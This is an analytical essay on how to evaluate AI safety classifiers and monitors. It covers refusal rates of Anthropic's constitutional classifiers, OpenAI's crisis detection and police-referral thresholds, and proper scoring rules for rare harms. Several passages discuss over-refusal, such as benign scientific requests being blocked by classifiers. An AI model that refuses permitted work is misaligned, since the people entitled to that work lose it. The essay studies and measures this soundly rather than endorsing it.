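Anthropic has published figures for several versions of its constitutional classifiers, which stop its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that an early version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 random conversations from the company's chat service. That is only about 19 conversations, so the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.6 points.

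*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a shadow deployment of a newer version in December 2025, which classified live traffic without blocking any of it. A probe that takes little compute sent about 5.5% of the traffic to a second, stronger classifier. Together they would have refused 0.05% of queries, so about 99% of the queries the probe sent on would have been allowed.

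Cunningham and colleagues compare this 0.05% with the earlier 0.38%, but the improvement is probably much smaller than that, because the earlier figure is a share of conversations and the new one is a share of queries. If every conversation had five queries, refusing 0.05% of queries could affect up to 0.25% of conversations. They also report a refusal rate of 0.073% for their own implementation of the older design, and the new rate is about a third lower than that.

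A refusal rate is also partly a choice. For several of their systems, Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold so that the classifier would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat. The rate therefore means little without a measure of what the system catches. For this, they report the number of serious failures that paid attackers found per thousand attempts. It fell from 0.019 for the older design to 0.005 for the newest, though the second figure is based on only one failure in about 198,000 attempts.

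None of these rates is a false alarm rate, because some of the refused queries may have been harmful. They do set limits, however. False alarms cannot outnumber flags, so when nearly all traffic is benign, the false alarm rate can't be much above the share of traffic flagged. If B is the base rate and R is the share flagged, then

precision ≤ B / R and hit rate ≤ R / B.

If one query in 100,000 is a real attempt to get help with such a weapon and R is 0.05%, at most 2% of the flags can be correct. If it is one in 10,000, the limit is 20%. So nearly every refusal can be a mistake even when the refusal rate is very low.

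An average over all traffic can also hide which users are most affected by the mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged benign scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. If scientific requests made up 1% of traffic and received all the flags, an overall refusal rate of 0.05% would mean that one in twenty scientific requests was refused.

In Google DeepMind's work on probes for Gemini, Kramár and colleagues measure false alarms on each of four kinds of benign material and misses on each of five kinds of attack. One of the benign sets is long inputs from random traffic, which they kept out of training and the choice of threshold. It therefore tests whether a threshold that worked on shorter, selected material still works on what users send. This matters because one established type of probe raised too many false alarms on long inputs. Treating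 every flag on random traffic as a false alarm is reasonable as long as real attacks there are much rarer than flags.

OpenAI has published estimates of how often users show signs of a mental health crisis. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) also reports how much an update to GPT-5 reduced responses that fell short of the company's guidelines, both in live traffic and on a hard test. The last column here is calculated from the test scores before and after the update:

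| | Share of messages | Reduction in poor responses, live traffic | Reduction in poor responses, hard test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.01% | 65% | 89% |
| Suicide or self-harm | 0.05% | 65% | 61% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 0.03% | about 80% | 94% |

OpenAI chose the test cases because they were likely to provoke bad responses, and warns that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". The table suggests that the size of an improvement doesn't always carry over either, since in two of the three areas the test shows a much larger gain than live traffic does. Neither the table nor the rest of the announcement shows how often ChatGPT makes the opposite error of treating someone who is merely sad as a person in crisis.

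The shares of messages are also uncertain. OpenAI says that small differences in measurement can change them significantly. Suppose a detector catches 90% of messages with signs of suicidal thinking and flags 0.05% of all messages. If its false alarm rate is 0.02%, the true share of messages with such signs is 0.033%. If its false alarm rate is 0.04%, the true share is 0.011%. A difference of two false alarms per 10,000 messages changes the result threefold, so even counting rare dangers requires a good estimate of false alarms.

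### Blame after a disaster

Courts and newspapers also evaluate warnings, usually starting from incidents. The best-known example is the L'Aquila earthquake trial, in which the court convicted six scientists who later won their appeal.

Small tremors had shaken the area for months before the earthquake. Suppose one such series in a hundred leads to a destructive earthquake. Experts who called for an evacuation every time would be wrong 99 times out of 100 and cause great hardship for the people who had to leave, but no prosecutor would charge them with manslaughter. Experts who never called for one would be right 99 times out of 100, but would be put on trial after the earthquake they missed.

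If a miss harms a cautious official by L and a false alarm harms them by k, warning is the safer choice for them whenever the probability of disaster is above k/(k + L). Suppose a miss means six years in prison and a false alarm is as unpleasant as one day there. The official should then warn at any probability above about 0.05%. With that threshold, a moderator at the chat service would block all 100,000 messages, since even the ordinary ones have a 0.1% chance of being harmful. The threshold depends only on the official's own risks and leaves out the harm a false alarm does to everyone else.

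The prosecution in the L'Aquila case argued that the experts had assessed the earthquake risk carelessly and that false reassurance had persuaded people to stay in their homes. This is a better accusation than failing to predict the earthquake, because an assessment can be careless whether or not an earthquake follows. But the same reassurance before a quiet month would not have led to a trial, so the outcome still determined whose work came under scrutiny, even if the court then judged that work on its merits.

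### OpenAI's threshold for calling the police

There is now a similar argument about ChatGPT. DW reported that on 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a school. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 but had not told the police.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister. An automated system had detected the account, and human reviewers then considered a ban and a referral to the police. They found no "credible and imminent planning", which the company's threshold required. Edelson, a law firm critical of OpenAI, reports in *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* that about a dozen employees reviewed the activity and some wanted to contact the police. It also reports that OpenAI argued for restraint because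 too many referrals could distress young people if officers arrived unannounced.

OpenAI then lowered the threshold. Under the newer criteria, the company can see a possible risk of imminent violence even if a user has not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the banned account if it discovered the account today. The letter dates the change to "several months ago", after the ban but apparently before the attack, so it was apparently not purely a reaction to the shooting. After the attack, the company promised to strengthen the criteria further and to reassess the thresholds of its automated detectors periodically.

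Since then, almost all the pressure has been toward more intervention. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised for not alerting the police. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports allegations that OpenAI's global affairs team overruled recommendations to alert them, which the company denies. British Columbia has also sued. OpenAI has extended its restrictions on conversations too. *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (Reuters, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end chats that seem fixated on violence, and that the company may pause accounts after several such chats. *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms* (Chen, 2026) reports that new limits on what teenagers can learn about weapons apply even when a question "appears harmless".

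These may all be good decisions, but nobody seems to have published the number of false alarms under the new threshold. OpenAI announced on 30 October that it had made more than 200 police referrals between July and September 2026 and that they were helping to disrupt violent plots. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the announcement omits how many led to arrests or charges, how the total compares with earlier quarters, and how many users it covers. Two hundred referrals could include 150 people with real plans or only 5, with the rest being mistakes. The number of dangerous users OpenAI did not refer is also unknown.

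Counting arrests would not settle whether a monitor's flags were correct. One of the two news stories OpenAI cited concerns a man in Brazil accused of discussing plans to kill his son. Rijo reports that he spent 54 days in custody and is now free with an electronic tag. His lawyer denies his guilt and objects that OpenAI gave investigators his messages without ChatGPT's replies. If he never attacks anyone, that could be because he never meant to or because the police stopped him.

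### When one incident is enough

Defenders of a failed rule can misuse the forecaster's dilemma by saying after every disaster that the critics have hindsight and that false alarms do harm too. But sometimes the critics are right, and one incident can be enough to prove it.

A single incident can show that a factual assumption behind a rule isn't always true. For example, a rule that requires a target, a means and a time assumes that people who plan violence will mention all three to a chatbot. One attacker who didn't disproves that assumption as a general claim, however many false alarms there are. The case doesn't show how often the assumption fails or what rule would be better, but it is a good reason to investigate both.

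Judgements made before the outcome are also valuable evidence. If employees did recommend calling the police in June 2025, they did so without hindsight. But the public heard about their recommendation only because of what happened later. If the same employees had also recommended referrals for twenty other accounts whose owners harmed no one, their warning about this one would be weaker evidence than if it had been their only recommendation that year.

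The critics' case also depends on how unusual the account was. Accounts that a dozen people discuss may be very rare, in which case referring all of them to the police would cause few needless visits. For a danger this serious, a rule can be right even if most of its referrals turn out to be mistakes. The dispute is therefore largely about how many other accounts showed the same warning signs, which OpenAI could count.

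### How to review an incident fairly

A fair review starts with only what the classifier and the human reviewers could see at the time. In the Tumbler Ridge case, that excludes the attacker's second ChatGPT account, which O'Leary says OpenAI discovered only after the police had released the attacker's name. The review then describes the warning signs in terms that someone could use to search the records without knowing how any case ended, since selecting cases by a feature known beforehand does not distort the comparison.

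The description must not be so specific that only the incident fits it, because then the signs will seem to lead to disaster every time. It helps if the person writing it has not read about the attack. The reviewers can also try a narrower and a broader version and report both.

Next, the reviewers collect every case with those signs over a fixed period, or a random sample if there are too many, whether or not anyone acted on it, and find out how each one ended. They must investigate each case equally thoroughly, or they will reintroduce verification bias. They can then calculate the share that ended in harm and compare it with the threshold justified by how serious each of the two errors is.

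Two incidents at the chat service show how the verdict can go either way. In both, someone comes to harm after a message that the classifier let through, and the operator considers a miss nineteen times as bad as a false alarm:

| | Calibrated misses an ordinary message | Complacent misses an ambiguous message |
|---|---|---|
| Messages with the same signs | 98,000 | 1,800 |
| Harmful ones among them | 98 | 180 |
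| False alarms for each extra catch | 999 | 9 |
| Verdict | Right not to flag | Should have flagged |

The incident reports for Calibrated and Complacent would look the same. Reviewers have to check the other messages with the same signs to see that Calibrated made a reasonable decision and Complacent did not.

The same calculation could support OpenAI's critics. Suppose 400 accounts a year show the same signs as the Tumbler Ridge account, and four of their owners go on to attack someone. Referring all 400 to the police would mean 99 needless visits for each attacker identified, and many people would think that worthwhile. If 40,000 accounts showed those signs and four owners became attackers, there would be 9,999 needless visits for each attacker, and the police would probably stop taking the referrals seriously.

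A real review would be less precise than this. Attacks are so rare that the share of cases ending in one would be very uncertain. The police investigate only the accounts they hear about. For the others, reviewers would have to rely on later arrests and news reports, which would miss anyone who made a plan and abandoned it. For referred accounts, reviewers would do better to record what investigators found, such as a weapon or a written plan, than whether an attack took place.

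Outsiders cannot currently do such a review. British Columbia's attorney general says OpenAI has refused to share the attacker's chat history with the province (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). Even with that history, the province would have only the case that ended in disaster and would still need records of similar accounts. OpenAI has promised a public safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, but Rijo notes that it has not said which figures the reports will contain. To judge the new threshold, readers would need to know how many accounts human reviewers considered, how many they referred, what the police found, and what became of a random sample of the people they decided not to refer.

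## Choosing a score that stresses rare dangers and stays proper

The best defence of failure-only tests is that a miss can do far more harm than a false alarm. Missing a request for help with a nerve agent could kill thousands of people, while a mistaken refusal delays a chemistry student by a few minutes. A test that counts only misses therefore seems to leave out very little. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* (Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers, 2017) describes the medical version of this argument. If a disease kills when missed and is easily cured when found, doctors should prefer a test that catches nearly every case, even if it also flags many healthy patients.

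Missing a harmful message often has serious consequences, which is a reason to flag messages at a lower probability of harm. But it isn't evidence that any particular message is more likely to be harmful, so it doesn't justify testing a classifier only on failure cases.

### Costs belong in the threshold

Let the penalty be c for a false alarm and 1 − c for a miss, where c is between 0 and 1. If a miss is k times as bad as a false alarm, c = 1/(1 + k), so c is 0.05 when a miss is 19 times as bad and 0.01 when it is 99 times as bad. Flores and colleagues trace these penalties to a 1922 paper on weather warnings. Protection costs c whether or not the danger is real, and unprotected harm costs 1. A needless warning therefore wastes c, and a missed danger costs 1 − c more than protection would have.

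If a message has a true probability p of being harmful, flagging it has an expected cost of c(1 − p), because flagging is a mistake only if the message is benign. Letting it through has an expected cost of (1 − c)p. Flagging is at least as good when

c(1 − p) ≤ (1 − c)p.

The term −cp appears on both sides, which leaves c ≤ p. Someone with calibrated probabilities should therefore flag at probability c or above.

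Lowering the threshold can make Calibrated as cautious as an operator wants. At a threshold of 0.001, it flags all 100,000 messages, just as Alarmist does at 0.05. An operator who thinks a miss is 999 times as bad as a false alarm can therefore flag every message without distorting any probabilities.

If the threshold already reflects how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, adjusting the probabilities for it too counts it twice. Suppose a developer gives harmful cases 19 times the weight in a test, and so selects a classifier that multiplies the true odds of harm by 19. An operator who also considers a miss 19 times as bad as a false alarm sets the threshold at a probability of 0.05, or odds of 1 to 19. The classifier outputs 0.05 when the true odds are only 1 to 361. The service therefore flags cases as if a miss were 361 times as bad as a false alarm, a ratio that neither the developer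 nor the operator chose.

Companies often use the same probability for several actions, and a wrong flag does more harm in some than in others. A wrong flag that only sends a message to a second classifier wastes a little computing time, while one that leads to a police visit can harm an innocent person. Each action therefore needs its own c, and only true probabilities work with all of them. Inflated probabilities would do no harm if everyone used them for one action, weighed its errors the same way, and set the threshold to match.

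A company that runs a classifier instead of blocking everything has accepted that false alarms matter, so its test should count them. If they didn't matter, as the argument from catastrophic misses implies when taken literally, c would be 0 and the best policy would be to block everything, with no need for a classifier. Catastrophic stakes also make it more important to estimate small probabilities accurately. With c = 0.001, the operator needs to know whether a message has a 0.0005 or a 0.005 probability of being harmful, and a classifier that gives both 0.05 doesn't help.

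### Proper scores as averages over cost ratios

Testers seldom know c exactly, and different users may have different values. They can deal with this by calculating the cost of acting on a classifier's probabilities at many values of c and averaging the results. At a given c, someone who acts on a stated probability q pays

1 − c if the case is harmful and q is below c,

c if the case is benign and q is at least c,

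and nothing otherwise. Let w(c) be the weight the tester gives to each cost ratio, which must never be negative. Adding up the costs gives a penalty for each outcome:

S(q, 1) = ∫ (1 − c) w(c) dc, with c running from q to 1,

S(q, 0) = ∫ c w(c) dc, with c running from 0 to q.

The limits differ because users with c above q miss a harmful case, while users with c below q raise a false alarm on a benign one.

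Any such score is proper, because acting on the true probability p gives the lowest expected cost at every c and therefore the lowest weighted total. The expected penalty has slope w(q)(q − p), which is never positive when q is below p and never negative when q is above it. The weight therefore changes how steeply the expected penalty rises on either side of p without moving the minimum.

The reverse is also true: every proper score has this form, apart from technicalities. For a smooth score the proof is short. Write S′ for the slope in q. The expected penalty must be flat at q = p, whatever p is, so

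p S′(p, 1) + (1 − p) S′(p, 0) = 0.

We define w(p) by S′(p, 0) = p w(p), and the equation then gives S′(p, 1) = −(1 − p) w(p). If a forecast of 0 or 1 has no penalty when it is correct, adding up these slopes gives the two integrals above. The weight can't be negative anywhere, because the true probability would then be a local maximum of the expected penalty instead of a minimum.

Shuford, Albert and Massengill published an integral formula of this kind in 1966. Flores and colleagues credit Savage (1971) with interpreting c as the rate at which one error trades against the other, and Schervish (1989) with recognising that the integral averages over decisions that weigh the two errors differently. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues, 2015) extended the result from probabilities to forecasts of averages and quantiles.

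Setting w(c) = 1 gives penalties of (1 − q)²/2 and q²/2, which is half the Brier score, so the Brier score has a constant weight of 2. Half of that weight falls on values of c above 0.5, where a false alarm is worse than a miss, and only a tenth falls on values below 0.10. The log score has the weight 1/(c(1 − c)), which is much larger near 0 and 1. It gives the range where a miss is ten to a hundred times as bad as a false alarm the same weight as the range from a hundred to a thousand times. This difference in weighting is why Complacent trails Calibrated by 18% on the log score but only 5% on the Brier score.

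The following table gives the total cost for the 100,000 messages at six cost ratios:

| A miss is this many times as bad as a false alarm | c | Calibrated | Complacent | Alarmist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 999 | 0.001 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 199 | 0.005 | 106 | 106 | 498 |
| 49 | 0.02 | 129 | 273 | 1,991 |
| 19 | 0.05 | 176 | 266 | 4,978 |
| 11.5 | 0.08 | 223 | 259 | 223 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 159 | 159 | 879 |

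Ehm and colleagues call a graph of these costs against c a *Murphy diagram*. If one classifier does at least as well as another at every c, it does at least as well on every proper score. Calibrated does at least as well as both of the other classifiers at every c.

Complacent and Alarmist can't be ranked this way. Complacent's error on the ambiguous messages affects only users whose threshold lies between its estimate of 0.01 and the true probability of 0.10. For everyone else, it does as well as Calibrated. Alarmist is far worse than Complacent at c = 0.02 but better at c = 0.08, because it no longer flags ordinary messages at that threshold. Which of the two is better overall depends on the weight given to each cost ratio, and the tester has to choose those weights.

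The cost ratios reflected in a calibrated classifier's AUC depend, strangely, on which classifier is being tested. Flores and colleagues restate a result by Hand (2009) that the AUC of a calibrated classifier reflects its average cost when c is drawn from the classifier's own stated probabilities. The classifier Calibrated gives 98% of messages a probability of 0.001, so its AUC of 0.88 almost entirely reflects how it would do if a miss were 999 times as bad as a false alarm.

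### Two ways to make misses count more

*Threshold weighting* means giving some cost ratios more weight than others. A tester who worries about misses raises w(c) where c is low. Outcome weighting, which multiplies the penalty on every case that turned out harmful, sounds like the same idea but gives very different results:

| | Brier score with harmful cases weighted 19 times | Average cost for c from 0.01 to 0.10 |
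|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 0.0479 | 0.00184 |
| Complacent | 0.0536 | 0.00265 |
| Alarmist | 0.0321 | 0.0145 |

Alarmist comes first under outcome weighting and last under threshold weighting, and the difference follows from the integrals. When only S(q, 1) is multiplied by 19, a user with cost ratio c still flags at probability c, but the penalty for a miss rises to 19(1 − c). At c = 0.5, the user flags at 0.5, with a penalty of 9.5 for a miss and 0.5 for a false alarm. The right threshold for those penalties is 0.05. Because the user still flags at 0.5, the classifier can reduce the penalty only by overstating its probabilities. Threshold weighting avoids this because each user's threshold always matches the penalties applied.

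A proper score can still weight errors unsuitably. The weather score, for example, penalises some false alarms three times as heavily as the matching misses. The tester therefore has to justify the weight separately from showing that the score is proper.

### The bounded Brier score

The simplest threshold weighting counts every cost ratio between two limits, a and b, equally and ignores the rest. Flores and colleagues found an easy way to calculate it, which they call the bounded threshold Brier score. They raise any stated probability below a to a and lower any above b to b. This step, called clipping, doesn't change the decision of any user whose cost ratio is between a and b.

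For a clipped probability q, the total cost of a harmful case is the integral of 1 − c from q to b, which is ((1 − q)² − (1 − b)²)/2. For a benign case it is the integral of c from a to q, which is (q² − a²)/2. Dividing by the width of the range gives

average cost = (B − B₀) / (2(b − a)),

where B is the Brier score of the clipped probabilities, and B₀ is the Brier score of a perfect forecaster who gives b to every harmful case and a to every benign one.

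Flores and colleagues leave out the 2 in the denominator when they state the formula, although their proof ends with it. With a = 0 and b = 1, the average cost should be half the Brier score, as shown above, but their version gives the whole Brier score. The missing factor doesn't affect rankings, but anyone who reads the result as a cost will get a figure twice as high as it should be.

For the 100,000 messages, we set a = 0.01 and b = 0.10, so a miss is between 9 and 99 times as bad as a false alarm. Clipping changes Calibrated's probabilities from 0.001, 0.10 and 0.80 to 0.01, 0.10 and 0.10. The clipped probabilities have a Brier score of 0.003978, and the perfect forecaster's score is 0.003647. Dividing the difference of 0.000331 by 0.18 gives an average loss of 0.00184 per message.

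Complacent's average cost is 0.00265, which is 44% higher than Calibrated's, compared with a 5% difference on the plain Brier score. Its error is the same size, but the average no longer includes cost ratios at which the error makes no difference. Alarmist's average cost is 0.0145, nearly eight times Calibrated's. Flagging nothing would have an average cost of only 0.00414, so an operator with these costs would do better to switch Alarmist off.

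The bounded score can also treat overstated and understated danger differently, which the plain Brier score can't do. Hoessly discusses an event with a true probability of 10%. A forecast of 0% has an expected Brier score of 0.10, and a forecast of 25% has a worse score of 0.1125, though most people would find the second forecast more useful. With bounds of 0.01 and 0.10, the bounded score averages 0.0945 for the 0% forecast and 0.0495 for the 25% forecast.

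A forecaster who says 10%, the true probability, also gets 0.0495. The bounded score is therefore proper but not strictly proper. It is the same for forecasts of 10%, 25% and 99%, since all of them lead every user in the range to flag. If Alarmist gave the ordinary messages the correct 0.001 but kept its 0.85 for the ambiguous ones, it would tie with Calibrated. To catch such errors, a tester can add a small multiple of the plain Brier score. The total weight is then positive at every cost ratio, which makes the score strictly proper.

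The choice of bounds can decide the ranking. If a miss is only 9 to 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the range is 0.05 to 0.10, and Alarmist ties with Calibrated for first place. Testers should choose the bounds before they see the scores, and check whether a slightly different range would change the result. Flores and colleagues suggest asking which thresholds are clearly too low, because the harm from acting would outweigh any realistic benefit, and which are clearly too high, because nobody would demand that much certainty. For a chat service, the question is how many users it would be willing to block by mistake to stop one attack.

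Giving each c equal weight favours the milder end of the range. Half the weight between 0.01 and 0.10 falls above 0.055, where a miss is at most about 17 times as bad as a false alarm. Flores and colleagues also describe a bounded log score, which spreads the weight evenly over the logarithm of the odds. Its midpoint here is where a miss is about 30 times as bad as a false alarm. With this score, Complacent's average cost is 68% above Calibrated's, and Alarmist's is about eleven times Calibrated's. The bounded log score is the better choice if the tester is unsure whether a miss is ten or a hundred times as bad as a false alarm.

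### The medical objection to the Brier score

Assel and colleagues objected to using the Brier score to decide which medical tests doctors should use. In one of their examples, 20% of patients have cancer that has spread to nearby lymph nodes. Missing it allows the cancer to return, while removing the nodes unnecessarily does relatively little harm. They compared a sensitive test with a specific one, as well as treating everyone and treating no one. The last column, calculated from the error rates, is the average cost for c from 0.05 to 0.20:

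| | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Brier score | Net benefit at 5% | Average cost, 5% to 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive test | 95% | 50% | 0.41 | 0.169 | 0.059 |
| Specific test | 50% | 5% | 0.14 | 0.098 | 0.093 |
| Treat everyone | 100% | 100% | 0.80 | 0.158 | 0.100 |
| Treat no one | 0% | 0% | 0.20 | 0 | 0.175 |

The Brier score ranks the specific test above the sensitive one, even though the specific test misses half the cancers. It even ranks treating no one above the sensitive test. These scores treat a positive result as a probability of 1 and a negative result as 0. Using the actual share of patients who are ill after each result instead narrows the gap, but the specific test still scores better, at 0.117 compared with 0.139 for the sensitive test.

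Assel and colleagues recommend *net benefit* instead. It is the share of all cases that are correctly flagged, minus c/(1 − c) times the share that are false alarms, and higher is better. At c = 0.05, nineteen false alarms cancel out one catch. For the 100,000 messages, Calibrated's 340 catches and 1,660 false alarms are worth as much as about 253 catches with no false alarms. The equivalent figures are 158 for Complacent and −4,802 for Alarmist. A negative value means that flagging nothing would be better. A graph of net benefit against the threshold is called a *decision curve*.

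The reply is that the examples show a problem with the Brier score's weights, not with proper scores. As Flores and colleagues put it, the plain Brier score includes cost ratios that no clinician would consider plausible. For a yes-or-no test that reports only 0 or 1, it counts a miss and a false alarm equally. Once the average covers only thresholds from 5% to 20%, the sensitive test comes first and treating no one comes last. Net benefit is itself the cost at a single c in different units, since

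net benefit = base rate − cost / (1 − c).

Decision curves and a bounded score always rank classifiers the same way at any one threshold. Decision curves suit an operator who knows the threshold, or whose candidate classifiers keep the same order across the plausible range of thresholds. A bounded score is more useful when the curves cross and the operator needs one number.

Flores and colleagues repeated the comparison with a million simulated patients and eight tests, models and default policies. The bounded Brier score ranked them in nearly the same order as net benefit at 5%. The main exception was treating everyone, which does well at 5% but has no net benefit at 20%. Because of the missing factor of 2, their table gives treating no one a score of 0.35 instead of 0.175. Puzzlingly, the model labelled well calibrated has a slightly worse bounded score than a model that underestimates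 risk. In the original design, the second model is a distorted copy of the first. With so many cases, no proper score should rank the copy higher, so the first model was probably not quite calibrated in the repeat.

Assel and colleagues still accept the Brier score as a general measure of prediction quality and have used it themselves early in model building. Their warning also applies to F1, which many papers on guard models report. In Assel and Vickers (2025), *The F score ranks diagnostic tests and prediction models inconsistently*, a more specific cancer test had the best F1, while the most sensitive one had the best net benefit. The two tests in the table show the same pattern, with an F1 of 0.59 for the specific test and 0.48 for the sensitive one.

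### When the worst model overall is the best one to use

In an example with real patients, Flores and colleagues consider tamoxifen, a drug doctors may offer to women whose risk of breast cancer is above some threshold. An older standard sets the threshold at 1.66%, other sources at 2%, and the US Preventive Services Task Force at 3%. These thresholds imply that a missed case is between 32 and 59 times as bad as unnecessary treatment.

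They compared four models on data from a US screening consortium. Two were logistic regressions, one of which included breast density. The other two used XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, and they adapted one of these to a 2% threshold during training.

| | AUC | Brier score | Log score | Bounded Brier score, 1.66% to 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, without density | 0.601 | 0.0263 | 0.156 | 0.000662 |
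| Logistic, with density | 0.606 | 0.0263 | 0.156 | 0.000662 |
| XGBoost | 0.574 | 0.0263 | 0.155 | 0.000662 |
| XGBoost, adapted to 2% | 0.591 | 0.0415 | 0.193 | 0.000545 |

The bounded scores are small apparently because they are totals over a narrow range instead of averages. The adapted model is clearly the worst on the plain Brier and log scores, but its bounded score is 18% better than the others'. A hospital that chose by the plain Brier score would reject the model that does best at the thresholds its doctors use.

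The example is less convincing as evidence for that particular model. Judging by the Brier scores, about 2.7% of the women developed cancer. Giving every woman that probability would yield a log score of about 0.12, better than all four models. So all four must be badly calibrated, and recalibrating one of the others might have worked as well as adapting the training. The result does show that a model's average quality over all thresholds can be a poor guide to its quality at the few that matter.

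### Weighting by what is known beforehand

A tester may care more about questions on pathogens than about insults, or more about an AI agent that can spend money than about one that can only read files. The score stays proper if the tester gives extra weight to cases based on their subject or what the agent can do, but not if the weight depends on the outcome.

Let x stand for everything the classifier can see in a case, and v(x) for a weight that depends only on x. The expected penalty is

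v(x) × (p S(q, 1) + (1 − p) S(q, 0)),

where p is the probability of harm given x. The weight multiplies both outcomes equally, so q = p is still the best answer. Weighting by x has the same effect as testing on traffic with a different mix of subjects. Waghmare and Ziegel state the general result: under a proper score, the best forecast is the true probability given the features, however common or rare each combination of features is.

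Giving the ambiguous messages ten times the weight of the others raises Complacent's shortfall on the plain Brier score from 5% to 8%. No weight can raise it above 9%, the shortfall on the ambiguous messages alone. Weighting by subject therefore helps little when the score is barely sensitive to small probabilities. Changing the weights on cost ratios had a much larger effect.

The two methods work well together because each subject can have its own range of cost ratios. The tester might count a miss as 19 to 99 times as bad as a false alarm for requests about explosives, and 1 to 4 times as bad for insults. An error like Complacent's, giving 1% where the truth is 10%, would incur a large penalty for explosives and none for insults, because even a 10% probability is too low to justify flagging an insult. The combined score is still proper if the classifier has access to the subject and the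 tester assigns the subject without looking at the outcome or the classifier's output.

### Harm that comes in degrees

So far a case has been either harmful or benign, but a fraud can cost someone ten dollars or their life savings. A classifier for such harms can state a probability for every level of severity. Let y be the actual severity, and F(z) the stated probability that it will be no higher than z. The *threshold-weighted continuous ranked probability score* is

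∫ w(z) (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz,

where 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if the severity turned out to be no higher than z, and 0 otherwise. For each level z, the squared term is the Brier score for the question "Will the harm be worse than z?" The weight w(z) determines how much each question counts. With w(z) = 1 everywhere, this is the ordinary CRPS.

A tester who cares only about losses above $1,000 sets w(z) to 1 above that amount and 0 below it. Allen, Ginsbourger and Ziegel (2022) show in *Evaluating forecasts for high-impact events using transformed kernel scores* that this is the same as replacing every forecast or actual loss below $1,000 with $1,000, then calculating the ordinary score. A case with no loss stays in the test. If the classifier gave that case a 10% chance of a $5,000 loss, the score penalizes the classifier at each level between $1,000 and $5,000. False alarms still count because the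 weight depends on the level z, not on the actual loss.

Lerch and colleagues tested this score on their simulated forecasters. The "uninformed" forecaster here states the same long-run distribution every time. The smooth weight rises gradually with z instead of jumping from 0 to 1:

| | CRPS, top 5% of outcomes only | Weighted score, levels above 1.64 | Weighted score, smooth weight |
|---|---|---|---|
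| Perfect | 0.96 | 0.018 | 0.053 |
| Uninformed | 1.48 | 0.019 | 0.062 |
| Extremist | 0.79 | 0.575 | 0.673 |

The extremist scores best when only extreme outcomes count, but worst by a wide margin on both weighted scores. Under the sharp cut-off, the perfect forecaster's lead over the uninformed one is tiny, so the two are hard to tell apart in a small test set. The smooth weight separates them more clearly, and it can also detect errors below the cut-off because it gives every level some weight.

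The names of these scores can mislead. Allen and colleagues use "outcome-weighted" for the corrected score that Holzmann and Klar proposed, which is proper because it weights the forecast as well as the outcome. For graded harm, it measures only how well the classifier predicted the severity of the harm that occurred. In *Weighted scoringRules*, which describes software for both kinds of score, Allen (2023) advises against using the outcome-weighted score for rare events with a weight of zero on all other outcomes, because the score is undefined when a forecast gives the rare event no probability.

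To make small probabilities matter, a tester has to change the weights on cost ratios as well as the weights on levels of harm. Suppose a request has a 0.1% chance of leading to a catastrophe, and a classifier states zero. Its expected Brier score is only 0.1% worse than if it had stated the true probability, and multiplying both scores by a large w(z) leaves that ratio unchanged. But if a miss at that level of harm is 999 to 9,999 times as bad as a false alarm, c runs from 0.0001 to 0.001, and the average loss from stating zero is 82% higher than from stating the truth. A tester can use a separate range of c for each level of severity, with lower values for worse harms, and add up the resulting scores, which gives a proper total because each score is proper.

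## Building a test set that contains enough dangerous cases

A proper score is an average over all traffic, which a tester has to estimate from labelled messages. Labels are expensive and harm is rare, so labelling messages at random turns up very few harmful ones. A tester can find more by choosing messages deliberately, and this avoids the faults of a failure-only test as long as the tester knows how likely each message was to be chosen.

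### Why a plain random sample falls short

Suppose the chat service can label only 2,200 of the 100,000 messages. A random sample of that size would contain about ten harmful ones. Calibrated's true hit rate at a threshold of 0.05 is 77.6%, but an estimate from ten harmful messages would typically be off by about 13 percentage points.

*Explainable machine learning for predicting in-hospital mortality in acute heart failure*, a Vietnamese hospital study, has this problem because its test set contained only 13 deaths. It reports hit rates of 76.9% for one model (10 deaths caught), 84.6% for another (11) and 92.3% for an established risk score (12), so each step in the ranking is a single patient. Catching 11 of 13 is compatible with a true hit rate anywhere from about 58% to 96%.

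*Needle in a Haystack* (2020) describes the same difficulty in fraud detection and rare diseases, and recommends labeling the most informative cases.

### Oversampling by a known feature

The three bands stand for any feature that the tester knows before labelling, such as the words in a message or the score from an existing classifier. The tester can spend the same 2,200 labels like this:

| Band | Messages | Labelled | Weight | Harmful ones expected in the sample |
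|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98,000 | 1,000 | 98 | 1 |
| Ambiguous | 1,800 | 1,000 | 1.8 | 100 |
| Plainly dangerous | 200 | 200 | 1 | 160 |

The sample now contains about 261 harmful messages instead of ten. Each message's weight is the inverse of its chance of selection. Each ordinary message had a 1 in 98 chance of selection, so each one in the sample represents 98 ordinary messages.

To see why this works, let sᵢ be the penalty on message i, πᵢ its chance of selection, and N the number of messages in the traffic. The estimate is

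estimated score = (1/N) × Σ sᵢ/πᵢ,

where the sum runs over the labelled messages only. Message i enters the sum with probability πᵢ and then adds sᵢ/πᵢ. Averaged over all the samples the tester might have drawn, it therefore adds πᵢ × sᵢ/πᵢ = sᵢ. Adding this up for all N messages and dividing by N gives exactly the score on the full traffic.

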